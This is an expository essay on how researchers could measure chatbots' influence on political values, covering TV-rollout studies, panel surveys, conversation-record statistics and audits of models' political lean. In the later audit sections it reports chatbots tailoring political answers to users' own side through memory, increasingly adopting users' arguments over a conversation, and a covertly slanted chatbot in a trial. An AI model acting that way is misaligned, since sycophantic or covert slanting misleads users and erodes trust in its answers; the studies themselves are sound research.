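Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this approach in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of US towns. The researchers compared how the Republican vote changed in towns with and without the channel:

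effect = (change in towns with Fox) − (change in towns without Fox)

Suppose the Republican share rose from 44.0% to 48.5% in towns with Fox and from 43.0% to 47.0% in towns without it. The estimated effect is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier vote removes any permanent difference between the towns, and subtracting the change in towns without Fox removes national trends.

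The result depends on the assumption that both sets of towns would have changed equally without Fox. That assumption would fail if cable companies had added the channel where voters were already moving to the right, or if some other local change had happened at the same time. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore compared towns with similar populations and cable systems, and checked that the towns that later received Fox had not already been shifting toward the Republicans. These checks can detect some violations of the assumption but can't rule out all of them.

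Across 9,256 towns, the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Most residents didn't watch the channel, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. The researchers estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending mainly on how they counted the audience. Researchers studying chatbots would face the same problem if they knew where people had access but not how much they used it.

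Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied a longer period in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019). Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network spread unevenly across Italy in the early 1980s, partly because reception depended on where the transmitters and surrounding hills were. The network broadcast entertainment and, at first, no news. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in places that had received the network early. The difference persisted through five elections.

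By 1994 nearly everyone in Italy could watch the network, so the effect the researchers detected came from a few extra years of exposure about a decade earlier. None of the randomized experiments has measured anything comparable. The effect probably didn't come from political arguments, because the network broadcast almost none. People who had watched it as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civically engaged as adults, which the researchers think made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. A chatbot could also influence politics indirectly, for instance by changing how much people read or how they reason, and a survey about its political answers would not detect this.

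### Why longer studies seem to find more

| What changed | Length | Effect on political views | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers paid to watch CNN | 4 weeks | Changes of 6 to 7 points in some beliefs and policy views; none found in vote choice | Mostly faded after 2 months |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | None found; 0.12 SD or more ruled out | None |
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative | None for attitudes |
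| Less divisive feeds on three platforms | 6 months | 0.027 SD less affective polarization | None after the change ended |
| Fox News added to a town's cable service | Up to 4 years | 0.4 to 0.7 points more Republican votes | Not applicable; the channel stayed |
| Early access to Italian commercial television | Several extra years | About 1 point more votes for Berlusconi's party | Lasted five elections |

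The short and long studies conflict less than they seem to, because the short experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect the size of Fox's town-wide effect. In the Fox and CNN trial, even if nine in ten people in both groups voted for Trump, the minimum detectable effect on his vote would have been about 6 percentage points before any adjustment for earlier answers. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that a Facebook experiment with 24,480 people could detect a change of 1.6 points in vote choice. The town-wide effect of Fox was less than half that, and researchers could detect it only because they had voting data from thousands of towns.

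Accumulation could explain why the long studies found any effects. Four years of Fox gives viewers far more exposure than four weeks of CNN, and children who grow up with a channel may form habits that last into adulthood. The Italian study supports this most directly, because votes still differed long after access to the channel had evened out. The X experiment suggests that effects can also last when a brief influence changes which sources people choose, and those sources then keep influencing them.

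The long studies have weaker control over other causes, and very small errors matter when the effect is half a percentage point. If towns with Fox News had been drifting toward the Republicans by an extra 0.1 points a year for some unrelated reason, that would add up to 0.4 points in four years, as much as the lower estimate of the channel's effect. Adding more towns would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. Random assignment protects against it, but nobody has kept a randomized media experiment going for four years.

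A staggered rollout offers a partial test of accumulation. Researchers can compare the channel's effect one, two and three years after it arrived in each place. Continued growth would support accumulation, while an early rise followed by a plateau would suggest a ceiling. If the places were already moving apart before the channel arrived, something else probably caused the difference. The test works best with several elections or surveys before and after the arrival date, but local surveys of political values are much rarer than election results.

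For now, the randomized studies are better evidence of how large the effects are over weeks and months, but the rollout studies give more reason not to assume that those effects stay small. Neither kind of study shows how fast a chatbot's influence would grow.

### How a chatbot differs from a channel or a feed

Everyone who watches a television channel sees the same programme, so researchers can measure its slant once and count the viewers. A chatbot's answers depend on what a user asks and what it has stored about them, and the user may go weeks without asking a political question. Two people with equal access to the same model can therefore receive very different amounts and kinds of political content.

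Viewers also tend to pick a channel partly for its politics, and can usually guess its slant. Most people probably choose a chatbot for help with work or study, so a slanted one could reach people who would never watch a partisan channel, including those with weak opinions, which are easier to change. But television and social media show politics to people who didn't ask for it, which the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial rarely did.

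A chatbot's stored memories could have a similar effect to the list of followed accounts on X. If a slanted version leads Ruth to say that she supports government insurance, the chatbot may record this and still tailor its answers to it after the company removes the slant. An experiment that switches a slant off should therefore clear the stored memories for a random half of users. Otherwise, if views don't return to where they were, researchers couldn't tell whether the memories were the reason.

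Television's uneven rollout is the hardest part of those studies to copy. The main chatbots became available across whole countries almost at once, leaving few places with similar people but no access. Italy was briefly an exception in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority, but that was far too short to reveal a change in values. People who took up chatbots early also differ from those who waited in age, education and occupation, all of which are related to politics. Comparing early and late users would mix these differences with any effect of the chatbots, a problem the television studies avoided by comparing places. A company could create a better comparison by releasing a new model in randomly chosen regions first.

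## Panel surveys and records of real use

Trials of chatbots have lasted weeks, so researchers who want to know how years of use affect people's politics may have to follow users in ordinary life. A panel study questions the same people repeatedly. It can run for a decade and show whether someone's views began to change before or after their chatbot use increased. Panel members use whichever chatbot they like, as much as they like, whereas Velez and colleagues paid participants in the eight-week trial to have ten conversations a week.

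The drawback is that people choose how much they use a chatbot, often for reasons that also affect their politics. Suppose Ruth's mother falls ill in June. Ruth starts asking the chatbot about hospital bills every evening, and the bills convince her that the government should insure everyone. A panel would show her chatbot use tripling and her views then moving left, although the chatbot did not influence them. Changed views can also lead to heavier use, because someone who is losing faith in their party may have new questions to ask. Researchers can adjust for income, education or illness in the family if they have measured them, but no questionnaire covers everything that might change both a person's habits and their politics.

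### How much of the measured change is real

Random error in people's answers is a particular problem for anyone studying change. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose a set of questions about equality has a reliability of 0.85, and people's scores in two waves of a panel, a year apart, correlate at 0.80. If the spread and reliability are the same in both waves and the errors are independent, the reliability of the change between them is

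(reliability − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

Only a quarter of the variance in change scores reflects real change. Most people's values hardly move in a year, so subtracting the first wave's score from the second's removes nearly all the real differences between people but leaves the measurement error from both waves. If the SD in each wave is 1, the change scores have a variance of 0.40, of which 0.10 is real change and 0.30 is error.

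This makes it almost impossible to track one person. The error in Ruth's change score has an SD of 0.55 (the square root of 0.30), so her score would have to move by about 1.07 SD before researchers could be 95% confident that she had changed. If her score moved by 0.6 SD and the average score stayed the same, the best estimate of her real change would be 0.15 SD.

Measurement error affects comparisons between randomized groups much less because the errors average out. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in average change would be 0.028 SD, compared with 0.014 SD if the questions were perfectly reliable. Researchers can make up for the noise by recruiting four times as many people, but a larger sample doesn't make the estimate of Ruth's own change more precise.

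Averaging also makes a panel's comparison of heavy and light users more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from factors that affect both chatbot use and political values. A panel with a million members would give a very precise estimate of a difference that chatbots might not have caused.

Doubling the number of questions, with new ones as good as the old, would raise the reliability of the scores to 0.92 and the reliability of change to about 0.40. Waiting longer between waves can help more. If enough people really changed over several years to lower the correlation between waves to 0.70, half of the observed variation in change would be real.

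### Stable differences and changes within a person

Researchers have often analysed panels with a cross-lagged model, which predicts people's values in each wave from their values and chatbot use in the previous one. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* that this approach confuses differences between people with changes within them. For example, if people in cities used chatbots more and cared more about equality, chatbot use would predict the next wave's values even if chatbots influenced nobody. This is because a single survey measures a person's usual values imperfectly, and heavy chatbot use would give a further clue to those values by suggesting that the person lives in a city.

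Their alternative splits each person's score into three parts:

score = average for that wave + person's usual distance from the average + temporary deviation

Researchers split each person's chatbot use and survey answers into a usual level and departures from it. They then test whether people give more egalitarian answers than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. Lasting differences between urban and rural residents don't affect this test, because they are part of each person's usual level. The model needs at least three survey waves.

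Comparing each person's values at times when they use chatbots more or less than usual can't remove the effect of an event that changes both their use and their politics, such as a mother's illness. This method is also poorly suited to measuring a slow shift. Someone who uses a chatbot every day throughout the panel never departs from their usual level, so they add almost nothing to the estimate despite having had more exposure than nearly anyone else. Researchers could instead compare how fast the values of heavy and light users change over the whole panel. That comparison would include daily users, but it would again mix the effect of chatbots with other differences between the two groups.

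### Whether a change lasts

With three waves, researchers can also check whether people's changes last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) sets out a test that compares people who answered 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale with people who answered 4 and then 2. If their views really changed, those who went up should still be well above those who went down in the third wave. If both groups were only varying around a settled position, the order of their first two answers should not predict the third, and the groups should have about the same average.

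Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour asked in the US General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change they saw was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

This is a reason to distrust any two-wave study that reports many users changing their minds. A political panel could run the test separately for heavy and light chatbot users. Finding that heavy users' changes lasted longer would be more interesting than finding that their answers varied more, though the groups might still differ for other reasons.

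### When the survey changes the answers

The meaning of a survey question can change even when its wording stays the same. Suppose Congress passes a new insurance programme between two waves. Ruth may now think of that programme when she reads "government plan", and change her answer because she dislikes its paperwork. A chatbot could have a similar effect by explaining that Medicare, which her mother likes, is a government plan. Ruth would have learned what the term refers to, but her view of what governments are for may not have changed.

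Asking several questions about each value makes it easier to detect a change in how people understand one of them. If answers to one statement about equality change sharply while answers to five others stay the same, the statement has probably taken on a new meaning. Researchers can also check whether the questions still correlate with one another as they did before. Random assignment controls for the effect of a new law, since the law affects both groups alike, but it can't show whether a chatbot changed people's values or their understanding of the question.

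Being in a panel may change people too. After her first interview, Ruth might read more about health insurance or ask the chatbot which plan is better, so the survey would increase the exposure it was meant to measure. She might also remember her earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Researchers usually guard against these effects by recruiting some new people for every wave. If the new people answer differently from otherwise similar long-standing members, repeated questioning is a likely cause, although dropout could also explain the gap.

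### A year-long panel on loneliness

Research on loneliness provides a model for a political panel. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Each survey asked how often in the previous four months participants had turned to a chatbot for company, regular chats or help with personal decisions. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt.

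In each wave, between 26% and 30% of respondents reported some social use of chatbots. People who felt more isolated in one wave tended to report more of this use four months later. Increased use also tended to precede increased isolation, so the two may reinforce each other.

The result depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. Heavier chatbot use predicted later isolation when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The single question may measure a feeling that changes sooner, or the result may be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In a political panel, answers to a question about health insurance might change while answers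 to a set of questions about equality did not, so researchers should decide in advance which result would count as a change in values.

Folk and Dunn also asked about events that might affect both loneliness and chatbot use, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. A panel survey of political values could record job loss, illness, moving and changes in where people get their news, but it would still miss anything the researchers didn't think to ask about.

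The panel has two other weaknesses that a political version could partly avoid. Participants had to remember four months of chatbot use, which few could do accurately. With their permission, researchers could use a chatbot company's records instead. Also, 54% of participants missed at least one survey. If the people whose lives had changed most were also the most likely to drop out, the panel would understate change.

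The French experiment by Fréget, Reshef and Senik gives the finding some support, since loneliness rose among people asked to have daily personal conversations with an AI. Fang and colleagues couldn't test this, because everyone in their trial used a chatbot. The panel and the French trial have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the direction of the effect is stronger evidence than either result alone.

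Other researchers have followed chatbot users for months to study well-being. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), for example, covers six months. No panel appears to link chatbot use to changes in political values yet. The quickest way to start one would be to add questions about chatbot use to an election panel that already measures values. Its earlier waves would show what people's values were before they used chatbots much.

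### How often people bring politics to chatbots

Published figures on political use range from 0.01% to over 40%, mainly because some count people and others count conversations. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports an October survey by the Pew Research Center. It covered 5,273 US adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). An earlier Pew survey, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, asked about news in general. The polling company Verasight put a broader question about politics to 1,000 US adults for *Views on AI in elections* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election for *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*

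The figures on conversations come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by the research group Free Systems, uses data that Anthropic released.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
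|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April 2026 | US adults who don't say they "never" use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults who get news from chatbots | 13% |
| AISI, 2024 | Eligible UK voters who sought information relevant to their vote | 13% |
| Pew, October 2026 | US adults who use chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Anthropic, Election Day 2026 | US Claude conversations that touch on politics | About 10% |
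| Anthropic, one week (reported in mid-October 2026) | US Claude conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, the same week | US Claude conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Free Systems, April and May 2026 | US Claude conversations mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic, one week (reported in mid-October 2026) | US Claude conversations asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

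These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone who once asked a chatbot how a bill becomes law could truthfully tell Verasight that they use chatbots for politics and tell Pew that they don't use them for this election. The survey figures also include people who never use chatbots, so the shares among users are higher. AISI's 13% of voters amounted to 32% of chatbot users. If about half of US adults use chatbots, as Free Systems reports, Pew's 8% of adults is about 16% of users.

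We can't convert a share of conversations into a share of people without knowing how unevenly those conversations are spread across people. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and 0.51% of the total are about elections. Those 510 conversations could come from 510 people who had one each, or from 51 people who had ten each. This matters for gradual influence because each of the 51 would have ten times the exposure.

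The two figures of about half a percent agree only by coincidence. Anthropic's 0.51% covers elections and voting, whereas the Free Systems figure covers conversations whose main subject is politics or public records. Neither includes every conversation in which politics comes up, which is why the 5.75% figure is so much larger. At these rates, a person who has one conversation a day would have about 21 a year that touch on politics and about two on elections.

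The rate also rises around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Anthropic put the share specifically about elections or voting at more than 5% on Election Day, at least ten times its level in the October analysis. Conversations about elections or voting accounted for practically all of the rise in political conversations. Most people wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Many voters know little about such contests, so a slanted answer could affect a person's vote without changing their values.

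### What conversation records can show

Companies' records don't rely on people's memories, but researchers still need a way to classify the conversations. Anthropic says its research tool has Claude read a sample of them and answer a fixed set of researchers' questions about each one. Anthropic has let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR use the tool to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

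Classification errors matter most for rare subjects. In a sample of 250,000, 0.01% is at most 25 conversations. If Claude wrongly marked one conversation in 10,000 as a request for voting advice, errors alone could produce the whole figure. Errors at that rate would barely change the 5.75% figure, but it depends on what counts as a social issue. Researchers can test both figures by having people label some of the same conversations.

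These records show what people asked and read, but not what they believed afterwards. The public data contain only totals for groups large enough to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't follow one person from month to month. If panel members agreed to share their records, researchers could connect each person's exposure with their later survey answers. They could also count how many chatbot answers leaned one way, which is a much better measure of exposure than hours spent with a chatbot. Members would still have chosen what to ask, so researchers would need a randomized comparison to show that the chatbot's answers had changed members' views.

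### Whether rarity limits influence

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention in ordinary life is much harder than changing their minds in an experiment. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar argument to the 2026 midterms. When one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Tadepalli would have expected the polls to underestimate the Republicans.

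The reply rate is good evidence that campaigns struggle to start conversations. The election result is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement. We can learn little from either about a chatbot that people already consult every day. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot company has already reached its users, so its main limit is how seldom they talk about politics.

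That limit is real, and it fits the eight-week trial, in which a chatbot looking for openings to discuss one policy found few. A few conversations may still matter if people take them seriously. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* points out that Facebook executives used to make a similar defence, saying that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, yet many people believed that so small a share could still shape elections. This is possible, but the usage figures can't show it because they don't measure effects.

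Another reply, in line with cultivation theory, is that slant can enter answers to questions that don't seem political. In April 2026, 0.34% of conversations with Claude were about taxes, not far below the share mainly about politics. A chatbot can describe a tax bill only as a cost to reduce, or it can also mention what the money pays for. Business operations and starting a business each accounted for more than 3.5% of US conversations, and advice on either may present regulations as protection or as an obstacle.

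How much non-political conversations shift users' political values depends on how many of them leave room for assumptions about society and how much effect each of those has. Nobody has measured either. About 94% of US Claude conversations don't touch on politics, roughly 16 for every one that does. If each had one-sixteenth of the effect of a political conversation, their total effect would match that of the political ones. But a request to fix a spreadsheet formula leaves little room for assumptions about society. If only a tenth of non-political conversations left room for them, each would need about 60% of the effect of a political conversation to match the total, which seems unlikely for a passing assumption in advice about a tax bill. Researchers could estimate the share that leaves room by adding a question about it to an analysis of conversation records. To measure the effect of each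 answer, they would need a trial that randomly assigned people to groups and varied the chatbot's everyday advice rather than its political arguments.

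## Audits of chatbots' political leanings

Companies' records can show which answers people read, but researchers use audits to test whether a chatbot's answers lean to one side. They put controlled questions to the chatbot and analyse what it writes, without measuring any effect on people. An audit can cover thousands of questions in a few days, and a company can run one before any user has seen the model. The result depends heavily on how the auditors ask the questions and what they count as neutral.

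### Multiple-choice political tests

Early audits often gave language models questionnaires written for people. Many used the Political Compass Test, which contains 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how much the results depend on the method. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. Without that pressure, three of the four OpenAI models they tested never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Models that avoided a choice usually said they had no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Answers that a model gives only under pressure are poor evidence of what its users read.

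Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, moved its position on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten nearly identical wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

The researchers then asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the free text. The opposite switch never occurred. Of the reversals that affected the economic scale, two-thirds moved the model's score to the right. The same model could therefore look more left-wing in one audit than in another. These models are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Auditors should still follow Röttger and colleagues' advice to limit their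 claims to the setting they tested, such as essays about tax, and avoid describing the politics of a model as a whole.

### Ordinary writing tasks

Röttger later worked with a team led from Chalmers University of Technology that tested models on ordinary writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 issues, most of them from online guides that match voters with parties, with 77 tasks such as writing a speech, a letter or a social media post. One version of each request was neutral, one called the proposal a good idea, and one called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 requests (107 × 77 × 3) for each of six models, or 148,302 texts.

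Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories from purely supportive to purely opposed, plus one for refusals. The table shows the number of issues on which at least half of a model's replies to the neutral requests fell into a single category.

| Model | Supportive | Balanced or neutral | No category reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
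| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model mostly opposed any of the proposals, but this doesn't show that the models favoured them, since the list includes both lower taxes and a new wealth tax. The neutral requests may also have invited support, because the researchers' example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

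On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are politically opposed, so part of each positive score probably reflects the models' tendency to write what the user seemed to want.

Comparing the models with one another removes much of this problem, because they all received the same requests. Grok was more conservative than the others on both the third legal gender (−0.46) and repeal (+1.92). It also supported requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others were neutral on average (−0.03).

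Even Grok's lean varied with the task. Of its 77 texts about a third legal gender, 12 were in favour, 25 were balanced, 37 were against and 3 were refusals. Texts that lean in different directions would partly cancel out for someone who uses a chatbot for many kinds of writing, but someone who always asks for the same kind of text might get the same lean every time.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats came closest to all six, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The measure also has a quirk. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2 and calculated

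distance = average of |model's score − party's position|.

A model that scored 0 on every issue would come closest to the party with the mildest positions, whether that party was on the left or the right. GPT wrote balanced texts on most issues, so its distance from each party partly reflects how strong that party's positions were. The planned human check of 540 of the classifications was also unfinished when the study appeared, so errors by the AI classifier could have affected any of these results.

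### What counts as neutral

Auditors can only call an answer slanted by comparing it with some idea of neutrality, and each idea leaves a gap.

| Idea of neutrality | How auditors test it | Slant they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Compare answers to requests from opposite sides | Equal flattery of both sides |
| Objectivity | Check each answer for signs of bias | A lean too slight to notice in any one answer |
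| A position between the parties | Compare texts with party positions | Assumptions that all the parties share |
| Perceived fairness | Ask people from different parties to rate the answers | A slant that neither side notices |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for a defence of Democratic health policy and the other for a defence of Republican health policy. An AI grader then checks whether the two answers are similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. A model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

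For political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also includes political even-handedness among its pre-release evaluations.

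These scores look inconsistent with the Swedish results, where Grok 4.3 leaned conservative on migration, crime and gender, and OpenAI's model wrote the most balanced texts. On even-handedness, Grok 4 did very well and GPT-5 did less well. Differences in versions, languages and issues may explain some of the contrast. But a single model could also produce both results if it helps each side equally when asked to argue for it, and leans one way when nobody specifies a side.

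A chatbot can be even-handed and still sycophantic. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to confirm that landlords are to blame for high rents, and her landlord asks it to confirm that regulations are. If it agrees with each of them at equal length, its answers are even-handed, but both people have heard only what they already believed. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, and the highest rate was 46%, for Opus 4.1. But many of the requests were for persuasive writing, so leaving out the other side wasn't always a fault.

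OpenAI judges each answer on its own, against a standard of objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
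- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without good reason

The answers to Ruth and her landlord would probably fail this test, because they amplify what each user said.

The evaluation scores bias from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions, but emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced moderate bias. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated in October, repeats the goal of objectivity and refers to this evaluation, but gives no newer scores.

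OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most answers aren't about politics. If 6% were, as in US conversations with Claude, the estimate would allow for bias in up to one in 600 political answers. That would still be rare, but the method is poorly suited to finding a slight, consistent lean. Every answer could give one side's case a little more space without the grader flagging any of them.

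The two companies' goals can also conflict with accuracy, because on some questions the evidence favours one side and equal treatment would mislead the user. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If that finding is right, a company that removed every measurable lean might make some answers less accurate.

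### Who judges the answers

All these audits use AI models as judges, mainly because 148,302 texts are too many for people to read. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since they may make the same mistakes. They can also apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

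Auditors can also have people from different parties rate the same answers, but they then need to report each party's ratings separately. If Republicans place an answer one point to the left and Democrats place it one point to the right, the average is zero, even though neither group considers the answer neutral.

Human ratings have a further weakness when a chatbot adapts to its user. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, so raters who see only answers written for people like themselves may miss the slant. Showing Republicans the answers that Democrats received, and vice versa, would help.

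### Testing the product people use

Many auditors send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. A consumer chatbot adds standing instructions from the company, web search, safety filters and often stored information about the user, and any of these can change an answer. Anthropic found that standing instructions could noticeably affect even-handedness. It tested the Claude, Grok and Llama models with such instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so differences in their scores could reflect the setup as well as the model.

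The Swedish study also used an API, with no record of earlier conversations. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma acknowledges that regular users have a conversation history and says that studying this is a next step for research.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) have begun to test the effects of that history. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 US users who let a browser extension put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races, and the researchers collected the answers in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. They warn that the results are preliminary and the numbers may change.

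The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on.

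ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so its answers with memory on and off would differ somewhat by chance. The researchers estimated this chance difference by comparing the two answers with memory off. The difference between answers with memory on and off exceeded it by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the participant's own side.

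These are standard deviations of the answers' ratings, so the result isn't comparable with the 0.034 SD change in people's attitudes in the eight-week trial. The average also doesn't show how the slant was distributed across answers. A shift of 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points here, which could mean that nearly every answer moved very slightly or that one in twelve moved by a full point.

Users would have had trouble noticing the slant. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, and the sources and tone hardly differed between the two settings. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

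Memory moved answers for Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so an audit that averaged over all users could have found almost no slant. An API test without user history would have missed the effect. Even the Princeton comparison may understate personalization, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

The audit took place over a few days, so it doesn't show whether the slant grows the longer someone uses ChatGPT. Researchers could test this by repeating the same questions in the same accounts every few months. In the accumulation model described earlier, *g* is the extra push a chatbot gives once a user's views have moved. The Princeton result makes a positive *g* more plausible, but *g* also depends on how much the tailored answers change the user, which the audit didn't measure.

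### Agreement within a conversation

A chatbot can also adapt without stored memories, by picking up clues during a conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models played users with various political outlooks. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without ever stating their ideology.

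The chatbot's answers moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, though this range doesn't measure how far they moved. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change turn by turn in nearly 150,000 controlled debates, each with five turns, using four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers counted a model as adopting a user's argument if it accepted or amplified that argument.

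When simulated users argued for positions that suited their politics, the rate at which chatbots adopted their arguments rose from 48% on the first turn to 82% on the fifth for left-leaning users, and from 9% to 19% for users on the radical right. A test that stops after one answer, like Anthropic's, would miss these increases.

Some of the gap arose because left-leaning users tended to defend positions that the models already favoured. The researchers therefore also assigned users a side to defend, so a left-leaning user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-leaning user might oppose it because it expands the state. When users defended the same position, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to adopt the left-leaning user's argument. Left-leaning users kept their advantage when two opponents argued in the same conversation, so the models weren't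 simply agreeing with whoever spoke last.

If commercial chatbots behave this way, sycophancy would push the two sides apart and could also move the average left, because left-leaning users would receive more agreement than right-leaning ones.

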